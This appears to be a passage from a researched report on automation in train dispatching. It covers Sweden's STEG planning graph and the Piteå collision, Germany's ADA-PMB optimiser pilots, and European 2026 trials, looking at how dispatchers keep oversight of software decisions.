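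The Uppsala researchers called the existing practice control by exception, because dispatchers stepped in when something departed from the timetable. In their alternative, control by re-planning, the dispatcher's main goal is to ensure that a valid traffic plan always exists (Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues, *STRATEG, A New Concept for Future Train Traffic Control*). Automation then normally carries out the plan (Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues, *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control*, 2010).

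A dispatcher who sees a conflict half an hour ahead can still choose where the trains will meet, but once both are approaching the same junction, the dispatcher can do little more than choose which one stops. If the dispatcher's decision is already in the computer, the software that sets the routes only has to carry it out. Unlike Britain's ARS, which decides at the last moment, STEG's automation follows a plan that the dispatcher wrote and can read in advance.

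An Uppsala dissertation, *The GMOC Model Supporting Development of Systems for Human Control*, adds that automation seems transparent to people when they can clearly observe it and have enough control over it. It favours displays that show the full complexity of a process over those that hide it. The drawback of controlling trains by editing a plan is that somebody has to keep the plan valid at all times, even on the days when it changes fastest.

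### How the graph works

Each train is a sloping line on a large screen, with stations along the horizontal axis and time on the vertical. A line marks the present, with the future above it and the past below. The designers swapped the axes used on paper graphs so that dispatchers could compare the graph more easily with the track diagram, and those in a trial adapted within an hour. These details come from Statens haverikommission's *Kollision mellan tåg 9207 och tåg 6032 på sträckan Piteå–Arnemark* (2017), the Swedish accident investigators' report on a collision in which STEG played a part.

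A train's line is white when the train has no conflict and yellow when it conflicts with at least one other train. To resolve a conflict, the dispatcher drags a line to a later time or moves the train to another track. STEG then recalculates the effects on all trains in the area shown. Dispatchers can also mark a piece of track as closed for maintenance.

At the planned time, an automatic execution function turns the plan into commands for the control system, which requests the routes from the interlocking. The function does not carry out a plan that still contains a conflict. When a train passes a station, STEG plots a small grey dot and shows how many minutes early or late the train is. The dispatcher can then "synchronise" the plan, which moves the train's planned line to match its last reported position.

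Direct editing is an interface primitive that ARS lacked. By dragging a line, a dispatcher specifies which train waits, where and until when.

### Two trains on a single track

In an invented example, a single track connects stations A, B and C, where trains can pass each other. Trains take 12 minutes between A and B and 10 between B and C. A train can leave one minute after the opposing train arrives. Train 1 runs from A to C and train 2 from C to A, and the timetable has them meet at B at 10:20. Train 1 is running 15 minutes late and will not leave A until 10:23.

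On the graph, train 1 now occupies the track between A and B from 10:23 to 10:35, and train 2 from 10:21 to 10:33. Their lines cross between the stations and turn yellow. The dispatcher can hold train 2 at B for 15 minutes or train 1 at A for another 11 minutes.

When the dispatcher drags train 1's line to hold it at A, a new conflict appears, although holding it had looked better. Train 1 would leave A at 10:34 and run between B and C from 10:46 to 10:56, but train 3 is due to leave C in the opposite direction at 10:50 and would have to wait until 10:57.

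| Plan | Train 1 leaves A | Train 2 leaves B | Train 3 leaves C | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold train 2 at B | 10:23 | 10:36 | 10:50 | 15 minutes |
| Hold train 1 at A | 10:34 | 10:21 | 10:57 | 11 + 7 = 18 minutes |

The dispatcher therefore drags train 1 back to 10:23 and holds train 2 at B instead. If a missed connection matters more than three minutes, the dispatcher can choose the other plan. Either way, once the lines are white, the automation can set the routes at the right times without further commands.

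### The test at Norrköping and the move to Boden

STEG first controlled real traffic in April 2008, on a part of the main line from Stockholm to southern Sweden that has both single and double track. According to Uppsala University's *STEG*, a first evaluation in May led to changes, and a new test period began in September. In November and December the researchers evaluated the system through observation, interviews, questionnaires, video recordings, dispatchers' diaries and logs of control tasks.

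Isaksson-Lutteman, Kauppi and colleagues tested STEG for six months and concluded in *Operative tests of a new system for train traffic control* (2009) that it supported the work efficiently and that the dispatchers involved accepted it well. Another Uppsala dissertation, *Future Train Traffic Control*, reports that users were satisfied and felt actively involved in the design. That involvement probably made STEG better, but it also makes their satisfaction weaker evidence, because the researchers were evaluating their own system with dispatchers who felt they had helped to shape it. The dispatchers' satisfaction also doesn't show whether trains ran more punctually with STEG.

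The same dissertation covers a multi-user version of STEG at a second centre, evidently Boden in the far north, which has used STEG since 2010. Dispatchers there could see plans that colleagues had previously kept in their heads. Mistakes in introducing the system caused complications, but attitudes were positive overall. Boden got STEG partly by chance. The mining company LKAB wanted to test a system for sending information to drivers on the iron-ore line, and STEG suited the purpose. Trafikverket later dropped the driver system but kept STEG because the dispatchers liked it.

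Dispatchers did not use STEG quite as the researchers had intended. The automatic execution function was not reliable enough, so Boden made it optional, and only some dispatchers used it. The others planned in STEG and then re-entered their commands in the control system, Argus. Their graph still showed what they intended to do but no longer controlled the trains.

### The collision near Piteå

On 21 September 2016, two freight trains collided on the single track between Arnemark and Piteå, which dispatchers in Boden control. Three people suffered minor injuries. Statens haverikommission reconstructed the dispatcher's edits from STEG's records.

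The dispatcher had been working on his own for about two weeks. Train 9207 was due to wait at Arnemark for train 6032 to come out of Piteå. Because 9207 was about 20 minutes early, he changed the plan so that it would reach Piteå before 6032 left. The new plan was sound, but a fault in its onboard train protection then delayed 9207. Its driver reported the problem at 16:43, and the dispatcher did not change the plan.

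At 17:01 the driver of 6032 asked to prepare for departure. Argus showed that the track between the stations was occupied. The dispatcher synchronised the plan, and STEG moved 9207's line to its current position, revealing a possible conflict with 6032. He thought the correction was wrong and dragged the line back, so 9207 again appeared to have reached Piteå. At 17:08 he opened the history to check where the train was and saw the line he had moved himself.

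A paper form for movements in Piteå's yard strengthened his belief because it listed two drivers without train numbers, and he took one to be the driver of 9207. He thought the track detection was faulty, so he authorised 6032 to pass signals at stop, which removed the interlocking's protection. The driver of 6032 stopped before the impact, but 9207 was still travelling at about 50 km/h.

STEG and Argus had both shown correct information, but the investigators called the history view somewhat ambiguous. It contained both the planned line and the recorded line for train 9207, and the main way to tell them apart was the angle and style of the train number. The recorded line ended at Arnemark, but it would have ended there even if the train had arrived, because STEG could not plot arrivals at Piteå.

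The designers deliberately left out plausibility checks to give dispatchers the same freedom they had on paper. A dispatcher could therefore drag a line back in time, even if this contradicted what the track equipment had reported. Like a reminder in ARS, a line in the past part of STEG's graph was ambiguous, because it could show either what had happened or what a dispatcher had once intended. Letting dispatchers edit only the future, and keeping the past as a fixed record, would separate the two.

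The accident is also a reason to question planning ahead. The dispatcher had scrolled the graph to show mostly the future, which left little room to follow what had happened to his plans. Several people who had helped to develop STEG thought that in the hour before the collision he had concentrated too much on later traffic, although his training had encouraged him to stay ahead. In its risk analysis, Trafikverket had considered the stress of switching between planning and carrying out the plan, but had classed it as harmless and as a matter of production quality.

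Other factors contributed to the collision. The dispatcher had learned to draw graphs on paper at the training school and first used STEG during practical training at Boden, which had no working simulator for Argus. The rules let him rely on a single method of checking where a train was. Boden's dispatchers authorised trains to pass signals at stop 200 to 400 times a month in late 2016, so a newcomer could easily come to see an "occupied" track as a probable fault. The investigators listed the system's emphasis on planning as only a possible influence, along with the decision to develop STEG with experienced dispatchers alone. One collision cannot show that re-planning generally weakens monitoring, but in this case editing the plan by hand did not keep the dispatcher informed.

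### A prototype becomes the national tool

Trafikverket had planned to replace STEG with a national traffic control system, NTL. In *STEG+CATO*, Joborn and Hammarberg described STEG as a prototype for NTL that was not built for large-scale use and could not handle the big-city regions. They expected NTL to reach control centres between 2016 and 2018. In 2017 it was still being built. Statens haverikommission noted that the developers consulted groups of users but had no systematic way of including both new and experienced dispatchers, the same gap as in STEG's development.

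The railway industry did not want to wait for the national system, and Trafikverket decided to introduce STEG at all its control centres under the name Digital graf (Angel, 2020, *Operativt beslutsstöd i realtid*). In December 2020 the national system was still to come, two years after its rollout should have ended.

Angel's report covers a pilot that sent the dispatcher's plan to a connected driver advisory system (C-DAS), which recommends speeds to the driver. Dispatchers had feared that it would add to their workload. The pilot found that it reduced their workload because they made fewer and shorter calls to drivers, but the pilot involved few trains and little re-planning. The plan also took several minutes to reach the driver, which Angel judged unacceptable.

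Dispatchers also feared that re-planning during a large disruption would take more work in Digital graf than on paper, and that they would lose control of the plan. During the pilot they went back to the paper graph fairly often when traffic was disrupted. Trafikverket attributed the problem to working methods in Digital graf and left it to the team introducing the system. It is still a serious weakness, because once a dispatcher turns to paper, the digital plan goes out of date, and the automation and the drivers lose the instructions they depend on. Some of the dispatchers who went back to paper had little or no training in Digital graf, so practice may solve part of the problem.

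### Why Swedish experience may not transfer to Britain

*A sociotechnical comparison of automated train traffic control between GB and Sweden* (Golightly, Sandblad and colleagues, 2013) starts from the observation that technology that works well on one railway does not transfer easily to another. ARS and STEG illustrate this because they handle unresolved conflicts differently. If a British signaller is too busy to deal with a conflict, ARS chooses a train, perhaps badly. STEG's automation does not carry out a conflict that a Swedish dispatcher has left in the plan, so the trains may have to wait until the dispatcher resolves it.

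The traffic also differs, since ARS handled busy London stations and the line to Piteå had nine trains on the day of the collision. Dispatchers with few trains can work out each meeting by hand. On a crowded railway, the same method might require more edits than one person can make, so good results at Boden do not show that British signallers could do without software that chooses for them.

### An optimiser that edits the plan

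When drivers receive the plan directly, differences of a few seconds matter. In Joborn and Hammarberg's example, two trains meet on a single track. If the second arrives 25 seconds after the first, they lose a total of 250 seconds. If the second driver slows slightly and arrives 35 seconds after the first, they lose 160. The extra ten seconds presumably let the signal clear, so that the second train does not have to brake and start again. The principle is plausible, although Joborn then worked for Transrail, which supplied driver advisory systems. Dispatchers do not have time to make such small adjustments to every meeting.

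The RTTP Updater is software that deals with meetings on single track where only some trains have a connected driver advisory system (C-DAS). A driver with C-DAS can follow precise advice and still meet a red signal because a train without it arrives at an unexpected time. RTTP stands for real-time traffic plan, which Trafikverket defines as the operational plan from STEG. The research institute RISE and Trafikverket presented the Updater in Borlänge in May 2026, according to FP1 MOTIONAL's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a set of posters from a European rail research project.

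A deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers, first estimates how long trains will take over the next stretch. An optimiser then calculates a proposed plan using mixed-integer linear programming, which can combine yes-or-no choices, such as whether a train stops, with continuous quantities, such as arrival times. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the arrival times in seconds in Joborn and Hammarberg's example, one condition could be *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁ + 35. The dispatcher sees the proposed plan in the traffic management system. For trains with C-DAS, the system uses the operational plan to calculate target points, each with a position, time and speed, and the driver receives advice on how to meet them.

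The developers tested the Updater on the line between Alvesta and Kalmar in southern Sweden, with a dispatcher using it in real time. They report that the running-time estimates were better than the dispatcher expected, the proposals were intuitive to handle, and trains following them ran as smoothly as expected. They also conclude that the Updater saves dispatchers from making tiresome small changes. The poster gives no figures for delay, workload or situation awareness, so these are the developers' judgements of a demonstration.

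### Does the dispatcher still know the plan?

A plan that nobody updates can mislead a dispatcher as badly as one that software changes. Near Piteå, the line for train 9207 stayed in the wrong place after the driver reported the fault. Software that kept revising the running time might have moved it. But when STEG did put the line in the right place at 17:01, the dispatcher moved it back. Automatic edits help only if dispatchers can tell why a line moved and have good reason to believe the change.

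Dispatchers may also learn more from drawing corrections by hand than from synchronising. On paper, they had to enter each correction themselves, and Statens haverikommission reasoned that this probably made them more aware of what the correction meant. Nobody measured this, but it fits Bainbridge's point that people understand a process better when they have been controlling it.

How much a software edit affects the dispatcher's understanding should depend on what it changes. If it moves an arrival by ten seconds, the same trains still meet at the same station in the same order. If it changes the meeting place, a dispatcher who misses the edit will misunderstand the next half hour of traffic. A railway could let software adjust times within a limit and leave the order and meeting places to the dispatcher. The limit would have to cover the total change since the dispatcher last confirmed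 the plan, because thirty edits of ten seconds add up to five minutes. Software edits should also look different from the dispatcher's own, since the history view at Boden had already made it too easy to confuse a plan with a record.

The Updater's developers say that handling its proposals can be automated. Dispatchers would then be more like ARS signallers, who watch software make choices, although the graph would let them see those choices earlier. To test how much dispatchers still knew, researchers could blank the graph at random moments and ask where the next few trains would meet. They could compare dispatchers who had edited the plan themselves with those whose software had edited it. Boden already records its screens, so researchers there could check the answers against the plan, which Balfe's team could not do in its recall test.

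## Germany's ADA-PMB: routing advice that people accept or reject

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs Germany's main rail network, has been piloting ADA-PMB since 2020. The name is short for "automatic dispatching assistance based on the production model for operations". Every minute, the software works out a plan for all the trains in its area, but the plan takes effect only when people act on it. If the dispatcher is too busy to read a recommendation, it lapses. By contrast, Britain's ARS sets a route unless a signaller stops it, and Sweden's STEG can carry out the plan a dispatcher has drawn.

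Dispatchers and signallers are usually different people in Germany. A dispatcher watches a corridor or a larger network, while each signaller sets the routes in a compact area and is responsible for safety there. To let an express overtake, the dispatcher telephones the signaller. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, explain that software could already detect conflicts between trains, but dispatchers had to solve them from experience. Deutsche Bahn's conference slides, *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo* (2024), list the loss of expertise and high workload under time pressure among the problems that led to the project.

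### From a snapshot of traffic to a card

To make a recommendation, ADA-PMB first collects the track layout down to individual signals, any closed sections, the timetable, the latest train positions and the routes signallers have already set. It keeps only the data for its own area, and usually looks only 20 minutes ahead because too much can change after that. It needs to look further ahead on single-track lines where passing places are far apart.

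The software then lists each train's possible routes and a set of speed profiles for each route. A train must be able to stop at every main signal and accelerate again, so even one stretch between two signals has ten profiles in Zieger and Richta's simplified example. The software also records which routes exclude each other.

Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, chooses a route, a speed profile and a place in the queue for every train. To save time, ADA-PMB gives it hints about where to look for a solution. Some hints come from rules of thumb, and many reuse parts of the plan from a minute earlier that still fit. If the old plan has nothing usable for a train, a machine-learning model predicts its speed profile. The model was trained on past traffic situations and the optimiser's solutions to them. Richta (2025), who heads the team responsible for ADA-PMB, reports in a slide presentation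 that these predictions improved performance by up to about 10 percent. The team also tried predicting whether two trains should swap places, but this brought no significant gain and is not in use.

The Gurobi solver has 60 seconds to find a plan, and the target on urban S-Bahn lines is under 30. ADA-PMB discards the plan if it could be more than 10 percent worse than the best possible one. Trains keep moving during the calculation, so the software compares the plan with their current positions and tries to follow the plan's speeds and times from there. It then uses the result to recommend changing the order of trains, their track or their line.

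The dispatcher sees each recommendation as a small card showing the trains involved, the place and the time left. According to Deutsche Bahn's slides, the time is how long the dispatcher has to contact the signaller.

ADA-PMB does not account for conflicts in which two journeys need the same vehicle or crew, partly because it lacks the data. It might therefore recommend holding a train whose driver has to drive another train ten minutes later. A dispatcher who knows this has a good reason to reject the recommendation.

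### How priorities change the advice

The optimiser minimises the total delay at customer stops in the area, taking account of train priorities. As a formula, this can be written

minimise Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (Σₛ *d*ᵢₛ)

where *d*ᵢₛ is the delay of train *i* at stop *s* and *w*ᵢ is the priority weight of the train. Zieger and Richta describe the objective in words and do not publish the weights. They also leave open how the sum treats a freight train that crosses the area without stopping.

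In an invented example, an express running three minutes late is catching up with a slower regional train that is on time. If the regional train waits at station X to let the express overtake, it will be four minutes late at each of its three remaining stops in the area, and the express will still be three minutes late at its only stop. If the trains stay in order, the regional train will stay on time and the express will arrive eight minutes late. The regional train has a weight of 1.

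| Plan | Regional train, three stops | Express, one stop | Total if the express has weight 2 | Total if the express has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake at X | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 12 + 9 = 21 |
| Keep the order | 0 | 8 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 0 + 24 = 24 |

For the same trains and track, the optimiser keeps the order with a weight of 2 and recommends overtaking with a weight of 3. The advice changes at 2.4, where 12 + 3*w* equals 8*w*.

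The better choice also depends on how the railway counts delay. If it counted delay only at each train's last stop in the area, the weighted total would be 4 + 3*w* for overtaking and 8*w* for keeping the order, so overtaking would have the lower total at both weights. A dispatcher who disagrees with a card may therefore have found a mistake in the plan, or may value the passengers' time differently from whoever chose the formula.

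### Why machine learning only supplies hints

DB InfraGO must not discriminate between the companies that run trains on its tracks, and some of those companies belong to its own parent. Zieger and Richta therefore considered pure machine learning unsuitable. A company whose train had to wait could reasonably ask DB InfraGO to explain the decision and prove that no better one was available. Both would be hard with a learned model, even if it found good solutions.

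They also rejected relying on heuristics alone. Most heuristics solve conflicts between two trains one at a time, and each solution can create a new conflict further on. The quality of the result is also hard to measure. An optimiser considers all the trains in the area together and calculates how far its plan could be from the best one, but its computing time grows faster than the size of the problem.

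In ADA-PMB, the learned model can only suggest where the optimiser might look, so it has much less power than it would in a pure machine-learning system. A poor hint mostly wastes time, because the optimiser can ignore it. But when several plans fall within the 10 percent limit and time is short, a hint could influence which plan the optimiser finds first, and therefore which trains wait.

A stated formula doesn't guarantee fairness either. If one company runs most of the expresses, a higher weight for expresses favours that company, even though its name isn't in the formula. But a regulator can inspect the weight and argue about it. Richta told a conference in November 2025 that the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator, rigorously checks the tool for bias towards Deutsche Bahn's trains, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support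 train dispatchers* (2025).

Train companies also distrust decisions that people make. The Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a group of railway companies, public authorities and unions convened by the German transport ministry, found that the industry sees some dispatching decisions as opaque. The taskforce wants DB InfraGO to tell those affected the outcome of a decision and the rules behind it. So people outside the control room also want explanations, but one that satisfies a regulator may be little help to a dispatcher who has three minutes to act.

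### What the 10 percent limit tells a dispatcher

The optimality gap is the difference between the total delay of the best plan found so far and the lowest total the optimiser has not ruled out, as a percentage of the best plan's total. Suppose the best plan has 200 weighted minutes of delay and the optimiser has proved that no plan can have fewer than 184. The gap is (200 − 184) / 200, or 8 percent, so the plan passes.

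That is useful evidence about the plan as a whole, but weak evidence about any single card. In the example above, with a weight of 3, choosing the wrong order at station X adds three weighted minutes. If everything else stayed the same, the total would be 203 and the gap 9.4 percent, so the worse plan would also meet the limit while giving the opposite advice about the same pair of trains.

The optimiser doesn't supply a reason that the card could show. In a doctoral thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Evaluation of Dispatching Algorithms in a Railway Lab Under Realistic Conditions*, Liebhold describes this problem with another dispatching system that uses Gurobi. A person might say that train 1 should wait so that train 2 can overtake, but Gurobi solves the whole problem at once and returns only times and routes. When it resolves several conflicts together, as it may, nobody can say which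 change solved which conflict.

This also makes it risky to accept some cards and reject others. Zieger and Richta say that the plan causes no further conflicts in the area, but their claim applies to the complete plan. If the dispatcher accepts an overtaking but rejects the track change that made room for it, the result may be worse than doing nothing. ADA-PMB recalculates a minute later, but by then a train may already be standing in the wrong place.

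A dispatcher would learn more from a comparison, such as "the express arrives five minutes earlier and the regional train four minutes later". The software could produce one by solving the problem again with the overtaking forbidden, although that would take more computing time. DB InfraGO plans to show the effects of a recommended change, which dispatchers could check against what they know about the trains.

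### Why advice goes unused when traffic is busiest

In the pilots, the cards appear in a separate window beside the dispatching system. The dispatcher reads a card, looks up the train numbers in the main system to find the place, and decides whether the advice makes sense. If it does, the dispatcher telephones the signaller. Zieger and Richta report, without giving figures, that recommendations go unused because of this procedure, especially when dispatchers are under heavy stress with many conflicts at once.

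If a dispatcher takes 30 seconds to read and judge a card, 30 to find the trains and 60 to make the call, each card takes two minutes. If five cards arrive together and all expire in six minutes, a dispatcher who does nothing else can act on three. In practice the number will be lower, because drivers and stations are also calling and the signaller's line may be busy. ADA-PMB issues new recommendations every minute, so the advice may also change during the call.

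On a quiet afternoon, the dispatcher has time to consider every card but could probably have solved those conflicts anyway. Each piece of advice also takes the dispatcher time before it helps, so the label "clumsy" fits the ADA-PMB pilots better than it fitted ARS.

### An optimiser against an experienced dispatcher

Liebhold's experiment suggests that busy periods are also when an optimiser can help most. She used a model railway at RWTH Aachen University that represents about 100 km of line and has original interlocking equipment. An experienced dispatcher and OptDis, an optimiser developed at the university, each handled the same 20 test cases. Software drove the trains and set the routes for both, so only the dispatching differed.

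Five of the cases had about nine train runs an hour, and the other fifteen had about eighteen. Liebhold drew random delays using typical values from a Deutsche Bahn guideline and replayed the same delays for the dispatcher and for OptDis. She also built four conflicts by hand. In one, a high-speed train arrived five minutes late, just as a regional express was due to leave ahead of it. OptDis made a new plan every minute, usually in less than five seconds.

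The dispatcher had six screens and could see forecast conflicts, but received no recommendations. OptDis also let the dispatcher test a solution on screen before submitting it. Liebhold concludes that the results suggest automated dispatching has significant benefits when situations are very complex and decisions have to be quick.

The experiment compared a single dispatcher with the optimiser. It did not test whether dispatchers do better with advice than without it. The dispatcher put decisions into effect by pressing a button instead of telephoning, so the optimiser's advantage cannot have come from avoiding calls. OptDis could not cancel a train, turn it round early or protect passengers' connections, which are among the choices that matter in a severe disruption.

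What OptDis treats as "optimal" depends heavily on the judgement used to set its weights. Liebhold multiplied each train's mass by a factor for its class, and by a further 0.1 for freight trains.

| Train | Weight |
|---|---|
| High-speed | 12.5 |
| Long-distance passenger | 6.8 |
| Regional express | 3.3 |
| Long-distance freight | 2.1 |
| Regional freight | 1.6 |
| Local passenger | 1.0 |

One minute of delay to a high-speed train counts as much as 12.5 minutes to a local train. Freight trains outrank local passenger trains because they are much heavier, at 1,887 tonnes against 129. A dispatcher could reasonably put the local passengers first, but that decision would count as a mistake in a comparison based on these priorities.

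### Two people who can say no

DB InfraGO wants to move the recommendations into the dispatching system. In Zieger and Richta's example, a warning symbol appears at a station where a punctual train is in the way of a faster one that is three minutes late. The dispatcher clicks on the symbol, sees the proposed overtaking and accepts or rejects it. An accepted proposal goes to the screen of the signaller, who also accepts or rejects it. The dispatcher and signaller need to talk only if they disagree.

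| Step | Pilot | Planned system |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the advice | Read a card in a separate window | See a warning symbol at the station |
| Find the trains | Look up their numbers in the main system | The symbol marks the place |
| Decide | Judge the card, with optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Accept or reject |
| Tell the signaller | Telephone | The system forwards the accepted proposal |
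| Signaller's reply | Part of the call | Accept or reject |

This removes the search and most of the calls. With the invented times above, a dispatcher could judge all five cards in two and a half minutes. Judging the advice would then take nearly all the time, so a dispatcher in a hurry could save time only by judging less carefully.

Dispatchers can only accept or reject a card. A dispatcher who likes the overtaking but wants it one station later has to reject the card and arrange the move separately, whereas in STEG they would drag the train's line on the graph to the other station. When the advice is right, a card is quicker to use than a planning graph.

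Double approval lets the signaller apply local knowledge, but it may be a weak check because the signaller may rely on the dispatcher's approval. Suppose ten recommendations are bad and each person, working independently, would catch half of the bad ones they see. The dispatcher would let five through, and the signaller would then let through two or three of those. If the signaller assumes that the dispatcher has already checked, all five get through. On a telephone call, the signaller can at least hear the dispatcher's reasons or doubts, while a forwarded card may show only that the recommendation was accepted.

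Requiring two approvals can also block good advice. If each person wrongly rejects one good recommendation in ten, only 81 of 100 good recommendations are accepted. Railways that introduce double approval should therefore record who rejected each recommendation, and preferably why.

Some lines have no separate dispatcher. On parts of the line from Munich to Lindau, the signaller receives the recommendation directly, decides, checks that the move is safe and sets the route. This removes the telephone call, but it also means that no colleague checks whether the plan is sensible. The interlocking still prevents conflicting routes.

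### Six pilot areas

Zieger and Richta list six active areas without naming them. Richta's later slides name pilots with matching traffic figures, so the two lists can be combined. "Mixed" means urban, regional, long-distance and freight trains share the area.

| Area | Start | Train journeys a day | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin S-Bahn | 2020, enlarged in May 2024 | 1,800 | Urban |
| Frankfurt to Hanau | November 2022 | 500 | Mixed |
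| Stuttgart to Plochingen | April 2023 | 950 | Mixed |
| Frankfurt, approach to the Ried line | July 2023 | 2,200 | Mixed |
| Munich S-Bahn, central section | October 2023 | 900 | Urban |
| Munich S-Bahn, two outer branches | February 2024 | 500 | Mixed |

On the central section in Munich, the optimiser did not consider alternative routes, so its cards dealt only with the order of trains. Around Frankfurt, it also recommended overtaking and changes of track. A good result with S-Bahn trains that all run at the same speed is therefore weak evidence that the system would work well on a line where expresses share the track with freight.

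DB InfraGO has to keep each area small enough for the optimiser to finish in time. A typical target is for at least 90 percent of runs in the peak period to end within the 10 percent limit. Because trains cross the boundaries between areas, neighbouring plans can conflict. Zieger and Richta describe a case where the plan for one area has a fast train overtake a slow one, while the plan for the next area still has them in the old order and makes an oncoming train wait far too long. The system now passes results between areas, but it calculates their plans at different times, so several runs may go by before the plans agree. Dispatchers near a boundary may see advice change for reasons they can't see on their screens.

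### What the feedback and the Frankfurt figures show

Dispatchers can give each card an anonymous thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anonymity probably makes them more willing to criticise the tool. If many dispatchers reject the same type of advice at the same junction, developers can check that junction for the cause, which could be a missing speed limit or a wrong stopping place.

A thumbs-down could mean that the advice was wrong, came too late or repeated something the dispatcher had already arranged. Dispatchers are also least likely to click when they are busiest, so the feedback will tend to miss the situations that matter most. And because it is anonymous, it can't show whether a particular dispatcher learns when to trust the tool.

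Richta presents firmer numbers from the Frankfurt area for advice about the order in which trains should merge. Trains ran as recommended 7,183 times, or about 70 percent of the time, and did not 3,048 times. When trains ran as recommended, their punctuality improved by an estimated 100 seconds on average. The effect varied widely and was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station, where many journeys start or end.

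The 70 percent acceptance rate does not measure whether dispatchers rejected the right cards. It may not even measure how often they took the advice, because in many cases experienced dispatchers would have chosen the same order without a card. The 100-second improvement may not all be due to the advice either, because dispatchers may follow it more often when traffic is light enough to carry it out, and trains also recover more easily then. The Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn repeats the figure as an improvement of up to 100 seconds, rather than an average of 100.

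DB InfraGO could settle much of this by hiding the cards during randomly chosen hours while the software kept calculating. It could then count how often dispatchers, without seeing the advice, choose what ADA-PMB would have recommended. Comparing total delay in hours with and without the cards would show whether they reduce delay across the whole area or only move it from one train to another.

In the magazine article *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, Richta (2025) warns of "algorithm aversion", in which people expect too much of a system at first and then lose all trust in it after a single mistake. Such mistakes are likely because staff enter some railway data by hand. If nobody has entered a track closure, ADA-PMB can recommend a route over the closed track. Richta wants training to cover where the data come from, how accurate the results should be and when people should not use the system.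 These aims are close to trust calibration, but DB InfraGO has not published a measurement of it.

### The pilots and PRISMA in 2026

The planned interface depended on PRISMA, a programme to replace DB InfraGO's regional dispatching systems with a single national one. DB InfraGO had announced the change for March 2025 and completed it at the end of June. Heise online's *New rail guidance system* reports that the switch took place over a weekend and was one of the company's largest IT projects in recent years. Soland (2025), in *DB InfraGo completes IT system migration*, reports that DB InfraGO had prepared a way back to the old systems but did not need it. The new group of systems, EDIS, gives dispatchers a uniform view of the whole network for the first time.

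New pilots began between Löhne and Bad Bentheim in October 2024, between Munich and Lindau in March 2025, and in the Kinzig valley east of Frankfurt in May 2025. The Berlin pilot had ended by September 2025. In November, Railway Gazette International listed four active regions: the Frankfurt area, Munich to Lindau, Stuttgart to Plochingen, and North Rhine-Westphalia.

At that time, DB InfraGO expected to show recommendations inside the dispatching system by December 2026 and to have the full digital workflow by the end of 2027. The taskforce's March 2026 report gives early 2027 as the date for the link to the dispatching system. It calls for at least ten pilot lines in 2026, followed by a staged introduction on roughly 10 to 20 sections of line, monitored by the Bundesnetzagentur. As of that report, Germany used AI for dispatching only in pilots. Some of the remaining work is basic, such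 as giving signal boxes wireless internet and a screen that shows signallers the wider line.

The taskforce also describes a "negotiator" component that would take account of train companies' proposals. Companies know which crews or connections are at risk, so their proposals could supply information the optimiser lacks. The component could also favour companies with the staff and software to send many proposals, so the regulator would have to watch for that.

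How well dispatchers can check ADA-PMB's advice may depend on staffing. The taskforce wants DB InfraGO to supervise more lines, with additional dispatchers, and to develop ADA-PMB so that the number of staff stays manageable. As with ARS, if a railway counts on the software when it sets staffing levels, dispatchers have less time to question it. Richta advises checking whether each AI system needs a fallback that works without AI, with people qualified to use it. For ADA-PMB, those people would be dispatchers who still solve enough conflicts themselves to stay in practice.

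## European trials of 2026: which decisions wait for the dispatcher

When a German dispatcher is too busy to read ADA-PMB's advice, the advice lapses. In contrast, a prototype at ÖBB Infra, which runs Austria's main rail network, counts down and then carries out its solution automatically unless the dispatcher steps in.

ÖBB developed the prototype in MOTIONAL, a project of Europe's Rail, the partnership through which the European Union and the rail industry fund research. CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes rail traffic management as fragmented between national and regional systems, and MOTIONAL was meant to prepare common European solutions. The partners agreed on requirements for automated decisions and decision support in Tahamtan (2023), *Requirements Specification for Automated Decisions and Decision Support for Traffic Management optimisation*. The project's summary page,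 Europe's Rail's *FP1*, reports more than 80 requirements, along with criteria for comparing methods on a common testbed.

In May 2026 the partners presented 26 demonstrations at Borlänge in Sweden, including the RTTP Updater. Each developer had used its own network and its own measures, so the results do not show which tool is best. *TE17 Enabler 17*, from Europe's Rail, rates the work on resolving conflicts at level 4 or 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where level 4 means tested in a laboratory and level 9 means proven in service.

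### What happens if nobody answers

The posters collected by FP1 MOTIONAL describe four tools that resolve conflicts and give the dispatcher very different amounts of say.

| Tool | What the software does | If the dispatcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ÖBB | Shows a conflict and a countdown | The software resolves the conflict when time runs out |
| Mermec, semi-automatic mode | Proposes solutions for approval | The proposal waits, except in emergencies, when the software acts |
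| Mermec, fully automatic mode | Detects and resolves conflicts | The software resolves the conflict |
| Indra | Resolves conflicts during busy periods | The software continues until traffic is stable, then leaves conflicts to the dispatcher |
| ENYSE | Proposes solutions and criticises them | The proposal waits |

Mermec, an Italian supplier, built software that explores alternative plans and ranks them by cost. RFI, which manages Italy's rail infrastructure, evaluated it. The developers report that expert operators accepted the tool, that users found the workflow intuitive and that its solutions consistently respected operational constraints. They also report a lighter workload, but give no figures.

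Dispatchers would need to know what Mermec means by an emergency to tell when a proposal will wait for them. If it means that a conflict is about to happen and no dispatcher has responded, the exception works like ÖBB's countdown. If it means a serious disruption, the software takes over in the situations its designers could least foresee.

Indra, a Spanish technology company, tested its tool in a virtual laboratory using Estonian Railways' timetable and network on the line from Tallinn to Paldiski. A dispatcher's changes to the plan created conflicts, and the software resolved them one after another until the forecast was stable. It then handed conflict resolution back to the dispatcher. The developers consider manual resolution more effective in calm traffic because an experienced dispatcher can draw on a wider range of solutions.

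This avoids the sudden takeover in a crisis that Bainbridge warned about, because Indra's dispatcher takes back control when there is time to think. But the dispatcher also inherits a plan made by the software and has to find out which trains now wait where. Indra concludes that its tool reduces workload, based on a drop in the number of forecast conflicts. That number measures the plan and doesn't include the time a dispatcher spends working out what the software changed.

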